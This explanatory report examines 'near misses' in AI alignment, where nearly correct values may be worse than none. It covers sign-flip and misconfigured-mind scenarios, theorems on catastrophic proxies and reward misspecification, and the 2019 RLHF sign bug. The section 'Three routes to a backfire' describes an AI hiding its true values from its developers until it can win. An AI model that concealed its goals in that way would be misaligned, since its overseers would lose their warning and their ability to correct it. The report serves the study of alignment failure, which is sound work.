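# Near misses in AI alignment: when a safety technique that partly works is worse than none

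## What is a near miss, and what is it worse than?

A near miss in AI alignment is an attempt to give an AI system good values that almost succeeds, but whose remaining error makes the outcome worse than if nobody had tried. People who worry about near misses think alignment may be an exception among safety measures, which usually give about half the safety when they half work. An alignment technique gives a powerful system information about what human beings care about. If the system also has a flaw in its goals, it could do things to people that it would have no reason to do without that information.

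### Background

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what the people who build or use it want. Developers can reward a model during training for answers that human raters like, give it written principles, or have it infer preferences from what people do. Theorists describe the target of all these techniques as a *value function* (many of the works below say "utility function"), a rule that assigns a number to each possible state of the world according to how good it is. Nobody has written out such a function for humanity, and it is not clear that humanity has a single coherent one. So a technique can at best give a system a *proxy*, a value function that resembles the intended one but is not identical to it.

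The standard picture of an AI without any successful alignment is the *indifferent AI*, whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare and which would end up killing everyone. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, explain why such a machine would be dangerous without bearing anyone ill will. A superintelligent machine with almost any final goal, even solving the Riemann hypothesis, would want the resources that people live on, and it would recognise that people might get in its way. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise argued, in a list of claims that Econlib (2016) printed, that human bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips, so every person left alive means fewer paperclips.

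Whether any outcome is worse than extinction is as much an ethical question as an engineering one. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an *s-risk*, short for suffering risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They start with individuals. Most people believe some fates are worse than death, and Sotala and Gloor cite a survey in which a majority of hospital patients with severe illness said this of relying on a feeding tube to live. They then extend the idea to civilisations. If a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and a life that never begins as 0, then a future with more unhappy lives than happy ones has a total below zero, which is worse than extinction's total of zero.

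Many s-risks would not reach that mark, so "s-risk" and "worse than extinction" overlap but are not the same. A future could contain astronomical suffering among a small fraction of its inhabitants and still be far above zero on this count. Sotala and Gloor accept that a classical utilitarian might tolerate such a future for the sake of its happiness.

### Tomasik's definition

Brian Tomasik gives the most general definition of a near miss in an undated essay on the website Reducing Suffering. An agent A tries to specify a goal or an outcome to an agent B, but a slight change to A's intention makes the result worse than if A had specified nothing. Neither agent has to be a machine, and Tomasik's evidence for the pattern involves people.

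In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email, supposedly from Google, warning that hackers had tried to get into his account. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was genuine. Charles Delavan answered that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password immediately. He said later that he had meant to type "illegitimate". His answer in effect told the aide to click on the fraudulent message and let the attackers in. Tomasik observes that neither a correct reply nor gibberish would have done any harm, but a reply two letters short of correct did. However, an aide who got no usable answer might have clicked anyway, in which case the typo made nothing worse.

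The other case, mercy release, involves no typing error. A Buddhist tradition that once encouraged people to free doomed animals on the spur of the moment has become a trade. Buddhist organisations order birds in bulk from retailers to release them, hunters wait to catch the freed birds and sell them again, and the process injures or kills some of the animals. This market would not exist if nobody cared about animals, but Tomasik also thinks that human concern for animals presumably prevents more suffering than it causes. Whether mercy release is worse than the alternative therefore depends on whether the alternative is a world without mercy releases or a world without any compassion for animals.

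"Worse" means worse by A's own values. Tomasik imagines an animal advocate, Anthony, who persuades Briana to care deeply about suffering. She notices how much suffering there is in the wild and starts campaigning to shrink wild habitats, which horrifies Anthony. By his values, it would have been better if she had taken up stamp collecting instead, though Briana might not think anything has gone wrong.

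In AI alignment, a near miss is a disaster in which the attempt at alignment fell just short of success. The term has a different meaning in accident prevention, where safety engineers use it for an incident that hurt nobody but easily could have, given a small shift in time or position.

### How the idea developed

A May 2012 draft on the forum LessWrong, *The AI design space near the FAI*, argued that nearly friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs whose makers never tried to make them friendly. ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI", then the usual name for an aligned AI.) Its leading example is an AI that truly loves mankind, concludes through a long chain of reasoning that mankind should be put down like a sick old dog, and releases a virus that keeps everyone intensely happy until they die. One commenter summarized the argument as follows. Designs close to friendly AI may be much worse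 than random ones that simply kill people, and human error makes it almost certain that the builders will end up with one or the other, so it is not obvious that pushing towards friendly AI helps. Another commenter objected that people are too unreliable to get anywhere near friendly AI and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills people. This objection still has force, because a near miss is possible only if the builders can get close to friendly AI.

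David Althaus explained near misses in 2014, in a piece that Tomasik's essay refers to. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, included them in a classification of the ways AI could cause vast suffering, which he sorted by how far the builders had managed to control what they built.

In *controlled AI gone bad*, the AI has exactly the goals its builders wanted, but those goals are bad. The AI might care about humans and no other minds, or its builders might want some outgroup punished. They might give every living person, including psychopaths, a planet or galaxy to run without rules. A more recent paper, *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, warns of a less dramatic version, in which an AI faithfully aligned with present-day values locks in their moral blind spots.

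In a *near miss*, the builders know the dangers and try to get things right, but they make a mistake. Gloor's main example is an AI whose goals include creating sentient beings and giving them good living conditions. A programming error or an unforeseen loophole makes the conditions bad, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures. He also allows for an AI that cares about people in the proper way but acts disastrously because its prior beliefs or its decision theory are faulty.

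*Uncontrolled AI* has goals that its makers never intended, or never intended to take over the world. The indifferent AI belongs here, but Gloor does not think it harmless. It might build fleets of robot workers that can suffer, simulate evolution in enough detail to create feeling minds, or go to war with other AIs. He notes that in all these cases the suffering comes from how the AI pursues its goal, not from the thing it is trying to make. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to use as few resources as possible on these methods, because it could turn the matter used for simulations into paperclips instead. (Gloor is more worried about an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as guarding a single paperclip, because it could use the rest of the universe for research and precautions.) The AI with the miserable creatures, by contrast, has suffering minds as its product and tries to make as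 many as it can.

A near miss is harder to distinguish from controlled AI gone bad than this suggests. Sotala and Gloor borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *flawed realization* for an AI that gets human values mostly right, but with a flaw that drastically changes the outcome. They suggest this could happen if the learning process gives too much weight to historical values. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they thought more important to avoid than the pain. An AI that absorbed their ranking would have learned values that people really held, so whether it missed its target depends on whose values it was meant to learn.

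*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) defines a *hyperexistential risk* as an AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that held an exact description of human values and maximised them would be very close, in the space of possible designs, to one that minimised them. Yudkowsky thinks few designs would produce such outcomes, because most simple goals lead to a universe that merely kills people, whereas a fate worse than death requires an AI that specifically selects very bad states. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* similarly argues that most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so most failed alignments wouldn't either, while a training process that nearly succeeds makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions. The guide therefore classes near misses as *agential*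 s-risks, in which an agent causes suffering on purpose, and the by-products of an indifferent AI as *incidental* ones.

### Worse than what?

All these claims compare the outcome of using a technique with the outcome of not using it, which this report calls the *baseline*. A technique *backfires* when it leads to a worse outcome than the baseline. Writers on near misses have used different baselines, sometimes within one argument, which explains much of the apparent disagreement.

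Yudkowsky's test for a hyperexistential catastrophe is demanding because the outcome must be worse than quick extinction. A virus that makes everyone blissful until they die is grotesque, but it doesn't meet this test because it leaves people no worse off than a quick death would.

Gloor and Tomasik compare near misses with an indifferent AI, and neither is certain that near misses are worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures in which humanity dies out could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain, so the harm from "extinction by an indifferent AI" is not a fixed amount. Gloor writes only that near misses "may be worse". Tomasik finds it not obvious that they are worse in total, because an AI that has learned most of what people value might know to avoid the most extreme agonies, whereas a paperclip maximiser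 running simulations for its own ends would have no inhibition against them. He makes an exception for a sign flip, an error that turns "maximise this" into "minimise this" and leaves everything else intact. The result could be so bad that even a low probability of it might settle the comparison.

The LessWrong draft instead suggests a milder baseline. It finds no solid argument that an AI built without any attempt at friendliness would wipe people out. As a counterexample, it offers evolution, which has no benevolence but produced humans, who give up some resources to protect endangered species. If unaligned AI were that mild, almost any botched alignment attempt would count as a backfire. But evolution is a single case, and many species have gone extinct despite human good will, so it is weak evidence that a machine with quite different goals would spare anyone.

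Experimenters need a baseline they can observe, and they can use the same model without the safety training. Suppose that model gives dangerous advice in 5 of 100 test conversations. If safety training reduces this to 2, the training has partly failed but has not backfired, at least if the two remaining answers are no more serious than the original five. If the number rises to 8, the training has backfired. This comparison is much easier to make than the other two, but it supports a much weaker claim. A model that does worse on a test after safety training isn't necessarily worse than a paperclip maximiser, let alone worse than extinction.

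### Three routes to a backfire

A technique can backfire because the AI *pursues a wrong value*. This is a near miss in the strict sense, and it includes the examples of the miserable creatures and the sign flip. It requires an AI powerful enough to reshape the world around its goals, and a proxy that is wrong in a harmful way.

A technique can also backfire because it *hides a fault*. In the list that Econlib printed, a paperclip maximiser would want to persuade its programmers that it is friendly, and would hide its real values until it was nearly certain of winning. If a safety technique improves only the behaviour that developers can see, the fault is no larger than before, but the developers lose their warning. This is worse than having the same AI with its fault in plain view only if the developers would have noticed the fault and acted on it.

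Finally, a technique can *postpone a failure* until the failure does more damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so she would risk death instead of a few broken bones, and a kind bystander should refuse to give it to her. Their parallel argument about AI has three premises: a safety failure will certainly happen; the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be; and safety measures increase how powerful AI can be expected to be by then. It follows that people should withhold the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and ask which premise the reader would give up. The certainty of failure is an obvious candidate.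 But the premises don't require the AI to have the wrong values, or even nearly the right ones, so the argument could hold where no near miss had occurred.

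## How can nearly correct values lead to the worst outcome?

A powerful agent steers the world towards the few states that its value function ranks highest. A proxy for human values can therefore be right about almost every state and still lead to terrible damage, if its errors are at the top of the ranking. The proxy could reverse the whole ranking, leave out something that people care about, overrate one very bad state, or give the wrong weights to things that really are good. It could also slightly misdefine something that the AI makes in enormous numbers. Some of these errors would produce an empty universe, which is roughly what an indifferent AI would produce anyway, and only some would produce anything worse.

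### A reversed sign

Suppose humanity has a single, exact value function, V, and an AI has a perfect copy of it. If the AI maximises V, it brings about the best state it can reach. If an error adds a minus sign, the AI maximises −V instead and brings about the worst state it can reach, as measured by V. It would still understand the world, plan well and know exactly what people care about, and it would use all of that to find the outcome they would hate most. Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay calls this scenario SignFlip and describes the AI spreading through every galaxy it can reach and filling them with torment.

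If a sign error reverses an AI's values, the outcome is worse when the AI knows more about what humans value. An AI that knew only that people like warmth would freeze everyone to death. An AI that also knew about pain, fear and loneliness could keep people alive and make them suffer all three. Tomasik gives the example of insects. Most people care little about them, so an AI with a reversed copy of present human values would have no reason to torment ants, but it would have a reason if activists had first persuaded the public that insects matter.

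How much worse things can get also depends on what V counts. Paperclips would be rare in nearly any future, so turning a paperclip maximiser into a paperclip minimiser would remove only the few that would have existed anyway. Suffering is also rare compared with the amount that is physically possible, so for someone who wants less of it, things could get far worse but only a little better. Tomasik points out that a universe with as much suffering as possible is the worst state both for negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering, and for classical utilitarians, who count both happiness and suffering. A value function that counted only happiness would have a much milder worst state, a universe with no happiness.

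Tomasik hopes that SignFlip is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and separate teams could specify the function independently and compare their versions. These precautions seem adequate against a mistake in one line of code, although such a bug did once reverse the training of a real language model. A stronger reason to doubt SignFlip is that its full effect requires an exact copy of human values, which nobody knows how to write. Reversing a rough copy would only roughly approximate the worst state.

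### Slightly wrong minds

In Tomasik's other scenario, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds creatures with slightly abnormal brains, which might have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This resembles Gloor's example of the AI that mass-produces miserable creatures.

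If each mind was meant to have a life worth +1 but has one worth −0.1, the error looks modest for a single mind. But the AI is trying to make as many minds as it can, and each one adds to the loss. This harm depends on the lives being worth less than zero. If the minds were odd but still glad to be alive, the AI would have wasted much of the universe's potential without doing worse than a paperclip maximiser.

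Tomasik expects the density of suffering to be vastly lower in MisconfiguredMinds than in SignFlip, because only the sign-flipped AI aims at suffering. It would search all possible minds and conditions for those that hurt most. The minds in MisconfiguredMinds suffer because of a design defect. A mind can be slightly wrong in many ways, and it would be a strange coincidence if the AI hit upon the most painful one. Even so, a universe full of mentally ill creatures would contain far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

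An AI's choice of which minds to copy could increase the total suffering. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's about 3 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate roughly 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Many animal advocates think a cow matters more than one twenty-eighth as much as a person. By their standards, a universe of misconfigured cows would contain more suffering than a universe of misconfigured humans. Tomasik calls this a crude calculation, since the computing power needed to simulate a brain might depend on its synapses or its mass rather than its neuron count.

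A negative utilitarian AI would largely avoid this scenario, because it would not try to fill the universe with happy minds. A value function that counts only happiness, which was the safest choice when the sign was reversed, would lead to it. So no choice of values is safest against every kind of near miss.

### A missing attribute

Leaving something out is a more common mistake than reversing a sign. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this mistake mathematically. It represents a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People prefer more of every attribute, other things being equal, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A designer gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the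 robot raises the proxy's value as far as resources allow.

The robot can settle only in a state where every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. If one of them were still above its floor, the robot would keep going, because it could get a higher score by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy mentions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes were in the proxy.

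The size of the loss depends on the baseline. The best division gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the division that maximises the proxy gives revenue and engagement about 7.1 each and the other two nothing, for a total of about 14.1 (calculated for this report). That is about 30 per cent below the best total, but it is below the starting point only if the system started above 14.1.

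Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states that are at least as good as u must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Under some technical assumptions, this holds when adding more of any attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy leaves out must have a low enough minimum value. If both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers true utility to u or below, however low u is and whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

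In the 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. In his example, people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total utility of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that includes only happiness leads to 4.25 happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot by itself show that optimising the proxy does harm. The condition is also too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

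Neth's replacement, *Actual Balance*, is easier to interpret. It holds if some attribute the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. An academic department that maximises its number of publications is an example, if no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing all the significant ones.

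He also criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for covering only what he calls *subset proxies*, which depend on some of the right attributes and ignore the rest. A proxy could instead include every attribute but combine them too simply, for instance by adding two of them up when one matters more. Or it could measure something that people don't care about but that usually goes together with something they do. This last kind of proxy is hard to avoid in practice, since people often use a measure because they can't observe the thing they care about.

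Both analyses measure the harm against the present state of the world. Whether the outcome is also worse than what an indifferent AI would produce depends on which attribute is missing. Suppose the attributes are the number of minds and freedom from misery. An indifferent AI that kills everyone leaves no minds and therefore no misery. An AI whose proxy includes only the number of minds makes as many as it can and uses no resources to keep them from misery. So a missing attribute can lead to something worse than extinction, but only if omitting it can make life worse than death. An AI that omitted beauty would give people an ugly world, which most would presumably prefer to being dead.

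Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the harm within their model. A robot that could hold every unmentioned attribute constant would do no harm by raising the proxy. Alternatively, the designer could keep updating the proxy so that it always mentioned the attributes that currently matter most. Neth replies that this requires the designer to measure every attribute and its importance, and that people use proxies because they can't do that. He thinks it is more realistic to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse, which works only if people notice in time and can still stop the system.

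### One wrong peak

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that leave nothing out. They write f(x) for the value humans give to a state x and g(x) for the value the agent gives it. The researchers who train the agent cannot guarantee that g equals f, only that g passes some test of similarity to f. They deploy the agent once g passes.

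They define an *optimiser* broadly, as anything that takes a value function g, a starting probability for each state, and a number k for optimising power, and behaves as follows. At k = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers in states where g is as high as possible. A proxy g is *catastrophic* for human values f if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance, the expected value of f falls to the lowest value in the model as k grows without limit. They also define a milder version, in which human value ends at or below a chosen level η (eta).

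In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction with two trains. It can send both trains straight on, turn only train 2, turn only train 1, or turn both, which makes them crash. People rate these outcomes 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, respectively. The agent gives the first three outcomes the same ratings as people do, but it rates the crash 1, so it prefers the crash to the other three.

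Cross and colleagues use the *Boltzmann optimiser* to illustrate growing power. It multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where e is about 2.718, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability from lower-valued states to higher-valued ones, and more strongly as k rises. The figures below are this report's own calculations from that formula, starting from equal probabilities for the four states. For comparison, the last two columns show an agent with exactly the human values and one with those values reversed in sign.

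| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash, faulty agent | Expected human value, faulty agent | Expected human value, exact values | Expected human value, reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.00004 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

At low power the faulty agent is hardly worse than chance, because it also likes the state that people like best. At k = 10 it still leaves the trains running safely almost a third of the time. The reversed agent dislikes every good state, so it reaches the worst outcome at much lower power, but with enough power both agents reach it. The junction has only four states, so an error about one of them affects a quarter of the possible outcomes, and human value falls as soon as power starts to increase. With many more states, the correct values would dominate at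 first and human value would usually rise before it fell, so anybody who tested such an agent at low power would see it doing well.

If someone instead picks an agent's favourite state at random, without regard to human values, and the agent pursues it with unlimited power, expected human value is the average of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, which is 0.50. The nearly correct agent brings human value almost to zero, so within this model the near miss backfires even compared with a random goal.

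Cross and colleagues first consider a world with a finite number of states, N, and a test that limits the share of states on which f and g may differ. If people rate no state as perfect, only a test that demands complete agreement excludes every catastrophic proxy. If the test allows even one disagreement, a share of 1/N, a proxy can pass by copying f everywhere except in the worst state and giving that state the top mark, as in the junction example. Twenty switches have 2^20 settings, slightly over a million, so a proxy could be catastrophic with a single error in about a million.

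A catastrophic proxy needs more errors if people regard some states as perfect. Suppose they gave 1 instead of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on. Raising the crash's rating to 1 would then only produce a tie, and some optimisers would choose the good state. A catastrophic proxy would also have to lower the good state's rating, which makes two errors instead of one. In general, if people rate m states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic proxy must differ from f on at least m + 1 states. With a thousand perfect states, for example, it would have to underrate all of them and overrate the worst state.

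That protection disappears in a continuous world, where a state is a point described by any fixed number of coordinates, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Both value functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The researchers draw states at random, and the agent passes if the probability that f and g differ by more than a tolerance α is below some limit β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every f, however small α and β are.

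The proof constructs the agent's value function by modifying f, the human value function. It starts with a state b where f is 0. It first flattens the top and bottom of f by less than α, so that no state reaches 1 and the test counts no disagreement. It then adds a thin spike at b that rises to exactly 1, and a second thin spike elsewhere that drops to 0, which keeps the function on its full range. The two functions now differ by more than α only inside the spikes, which can be so thin that the random samples almost never land there. But b is now the state the agent values most, so as the agent's power grows, all the probability gathers around b, where human value is close to zero.

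Suppose β is one in a million. A million random samples would then hit the spikes less than once on average, while a powerful agent would find the fatal one. Random testing can miss this danger because it measures how often the proxy is wrong, while the result of optimisation depends on where it is wrong. Testing the worst state itself would rule out a spike exactly there, but it would not rule out proxies that reduce human value to any level above zero, however small.

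### The wrong exchange rate

An agent could also always prefer more of everything that people value, have no strange spikes in its values, and still trade one good thing against another at the wrong rate. Cross and colleagues call this a *trade-off proxy*.

Their theorem for this case uses the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, a trade-off proxy can reduce human value to η or less exactly when some point on the frontier has a human value of η or less. This is because, for any point on the frontier, one can design a proxy value function that rises with every attribute and has its maximum there. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could spend its whole budget on serving as many cheap meals as possible and leave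 satisfaction at its minimum, even though it would always prefer a satisfied customer to a dissatisfied one.

The size of the loss depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose that people value two attributes, a and b, at 2a + b, while the agent maximises a + 2b. If the two share a fixed budget, so that a + b is at most 1, people would choose only a and get a value of 2. The agent chooses only b, which people value at 1. If the limit is instead that a² + b² is at most 1, both would choose a mixture, and a fairly serious error about relative importance reduces human value by only a fifth, from about 2.24 to 1.79 (calculated here).

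Trade-off errors are also less likely to lead to the worst outcome. The agent always ends up on the frontier, so it never wastes anything that people want. Its outcome can be the worst in the model only if some point on the frontier has no possible state below it in every respect. Cross and colleagues find this possible but "not terribly natural". It cannot happen if the model contains a state where every attribute is at its lowest at once, since that state would be worse. For example, a restaurant that serves nothing and satisfies nobody is worse than one that serves only terrible meals.

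### How far the theorems reach

The existence of a catastrophic proxy does not mean that training will produce it. Cross and colleagues admit this and describe the proxy in their continuous proof as not particularly natural. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function. There is some evidence that machine learning tends to produce simple functions, and a thin spike on the worst state looks like an unnecessary complication. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so neither the proof nor this argument is enough to estimate how likely a near miss is.

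The word "catastrophic" also refers only to the lowest state in the model, whatever that is. If the lowest state is a dead universe, with a value of 0, a catastrophic proxy is as bad as extinction and no worse than the usual paperclip maximiser. If the model also includes a state of vast suffering and ranks it below extinction, that state gets 0 and extinction moves up to, say, 0.5. Under the same theorem, a catastrophic proxy then leads to something much worse than extinction. Which model is right depends on whether such suffering is possible and whether one thinks it is worse than nothing.

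The 0.50 for the random agent in the railway example has a similar weakness. Three of the four settings avoid a crash, so a random goal does fairly well. But most arrangements of matter contain no people, so a powerful AI with a random goal would probably leave a world without any. If so, a near miss is worse than an indifferent AI only if its error leads to something worse than a world without people.

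In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes, and they distinguish two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or what people want, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. It is useless but harmless. The second is a highly capable agent that optimises an arbitrary objective. It would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and the result would probably have almost no value for anyone. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two baselines.

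Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain. Under their conditions, optimising an objective with less information than this must give results below the threshold on average. The minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as the results of optimising an arbitrary objective get closer to worthless. The second is 1 divided by the highest probability that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. If each outcome is very unlikely to be available, the designer has to supply a huge list of alternatives, which they think could require millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent.

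The minimum depends heavily on the inputs. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a figure of 0.01 for the results of an arbitrary objective, and a one-in-a-million chance that a given outcome is available, the formula requires only about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes (this report's calculation). That is a lower limit, so the real requirement could be larger. The paper's own far higher estimate assumes that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The paper extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but still allows no generalisation from one group to another, although learning systems are useful largely because they generalise.

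Even if all this is true, it does not show that nearly correct values are worse than unrelated ones. The catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues consider are no worse than what an agent with an arbitrary objective would produce. They mention separately that an agent which maximised the exact opposite of human preferences would typically do far worse. So their theorem gives a reason to expect an imperfect objective to lead to something like the ordinary paperclip future, but the worst outcome would take a special error, such as a reversed sign.

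They also prove that limited optimisation of an imperfect objective can do better than the useless robot, under mild conditions and with a suitable objective. Limiting power does sacrifice performance when the values are exact, as the railway agent with exact values reaches 0.87 at k = 10 and only 0.61 at k = 1. Cross and colleagues similarly recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best.

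### Small differences between people

The idea behind these theorems had already appeared in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which argued that losing even one dimension of human value could make the future worthless. If an AI had every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might repeat one ideal experience forever. If it lacked the wish for contact with reality, it might put everyone into a machine that simulates a pleasant life. The AI researcher Katja Grace has objected that these are rather specific departures from human values, so they don't show that most small differences would be ruinous.

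In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks the best general case for fragility comes from *extremal Goodhart*. Two value functions that agree on familiar situations may stop resembling each other in the much larger space that an extreme optimiser searches. If so, a state's top score under the slightly wrong function is no evidence of its true value, and one should expect the state to be about as good as a random one. This is again a reason to expect a future as worthless as paperclips, but not the worst possible future. The worst outcome would require the two functions to be opposed at the extreme, not merely unrelated.

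Carlsmith objects that the argument applies to people too. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. The reasoning in *Value is Fragile* implies that their values would destroy nearly everything of worth. Classical and negative utilitarians have similar brains and cultures and often read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. If every small difference is fatal under extreme optimisation, then most people are paperclip maximisers from each other's point of view, and anyone changed by reading a book or falling in love is one from the point of view of their earlier self.

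One could accept that conclusion, or suppose that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith considers such agreement a convenient assumption that nobody has defended. He thinks many people would bring about something much better than paperclips if they were in charge. If that is right, extreme optimisation can still lead to acceptable outcomes despite some differences in values, and one would have to show why the differences between people and an almost aligned AI are more harmful.

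The objection weakens the step from "the values differ slightly" to "the outcome will be terrible". People's values differ in millions of ways, yet one decent person's ideal is rarely something another would find terrible. The objection does not affect the proofs by Cross and colleagues, which do not require g to belong to a machine. If one person's favourite state happened to be another's worst, the first person's values would be a catastrophic proxy for the second's.

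Tomasik suggests that people might be safer than a nearly aligned AI because human brains are biologically alike and basic instincts probably prevent the most extreme changes in values. It is hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as physically possible, but an AI without human psychology could have that goal after a single mistake. Still, he doesn't think human nature is a reliable safeguard, since many Christians and Muslims have believed for centuries that a perfectly good God justly tortures most of humanity forever.

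## Has training ever produced the opposite of what was intended?

This has happened at least once, in 2019, when a coding mistake at OpenAI trained a language model to write exactly the kind of text that OpenAI had told its human raters to reject. In later experiments, researchers produced partial reversals by training models on a narrow set of bad examples. The models then behaved badly on subjects the examples didn't cover.

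Only the 2019 case was a failure inside an alignment method. In the later experiments, researchers deliberately used bad training data, so the results show that training can reverse a model's behaviour, but not that a safety technique would do so.

### The sign error of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early use of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. One task for GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, was to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way, about 24 words or word fragments at a time. Hired labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices and could then give any continuation a score, r. GPT-2 generated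 two million continuations during training, with r as the training signal. When everything worked, 5,000 human comparisons were enough for labellers to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases.

A model that pursues only the score tends to drift into nonsense that happens to score well. In a test with an automatic measure of sentiment, the output began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

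R = r − β · log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability the trained model gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β (beta) sets how much the penalty counts. If training makes a continuation 100 times as likely, the logarithm is about 4.6, so the penalty is 4.6β. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's output is the *KL divergence* between the two models, so the term is called the *KL penalty*. The labellers judged only the mood of the text, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

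Then someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They don't print the faulty code, but their description fits the formula if one flip reversed all of R, including the penalty, and the other restored the penalty's normal sign. The table shows the effect on three kinds of text, using invented numbers.

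| Kind of text | Rating r | Penalty | Correct signs (r − penalty) | Everything reversed (−r + penalty) | Only the rating reversed (−r − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and happy | 3 | 1 | **2** | −2 | −4 |
| Fluent and offensive | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | **10** | −10 |

Reversing the sign of the whole reward turns the penalty for straying from ordinary language into a bonus, so training favors gibberish. If the penalty is then restored, training favors well-written text that raters hate.

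The labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it had to continue. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have allowed a labeller to end the run.

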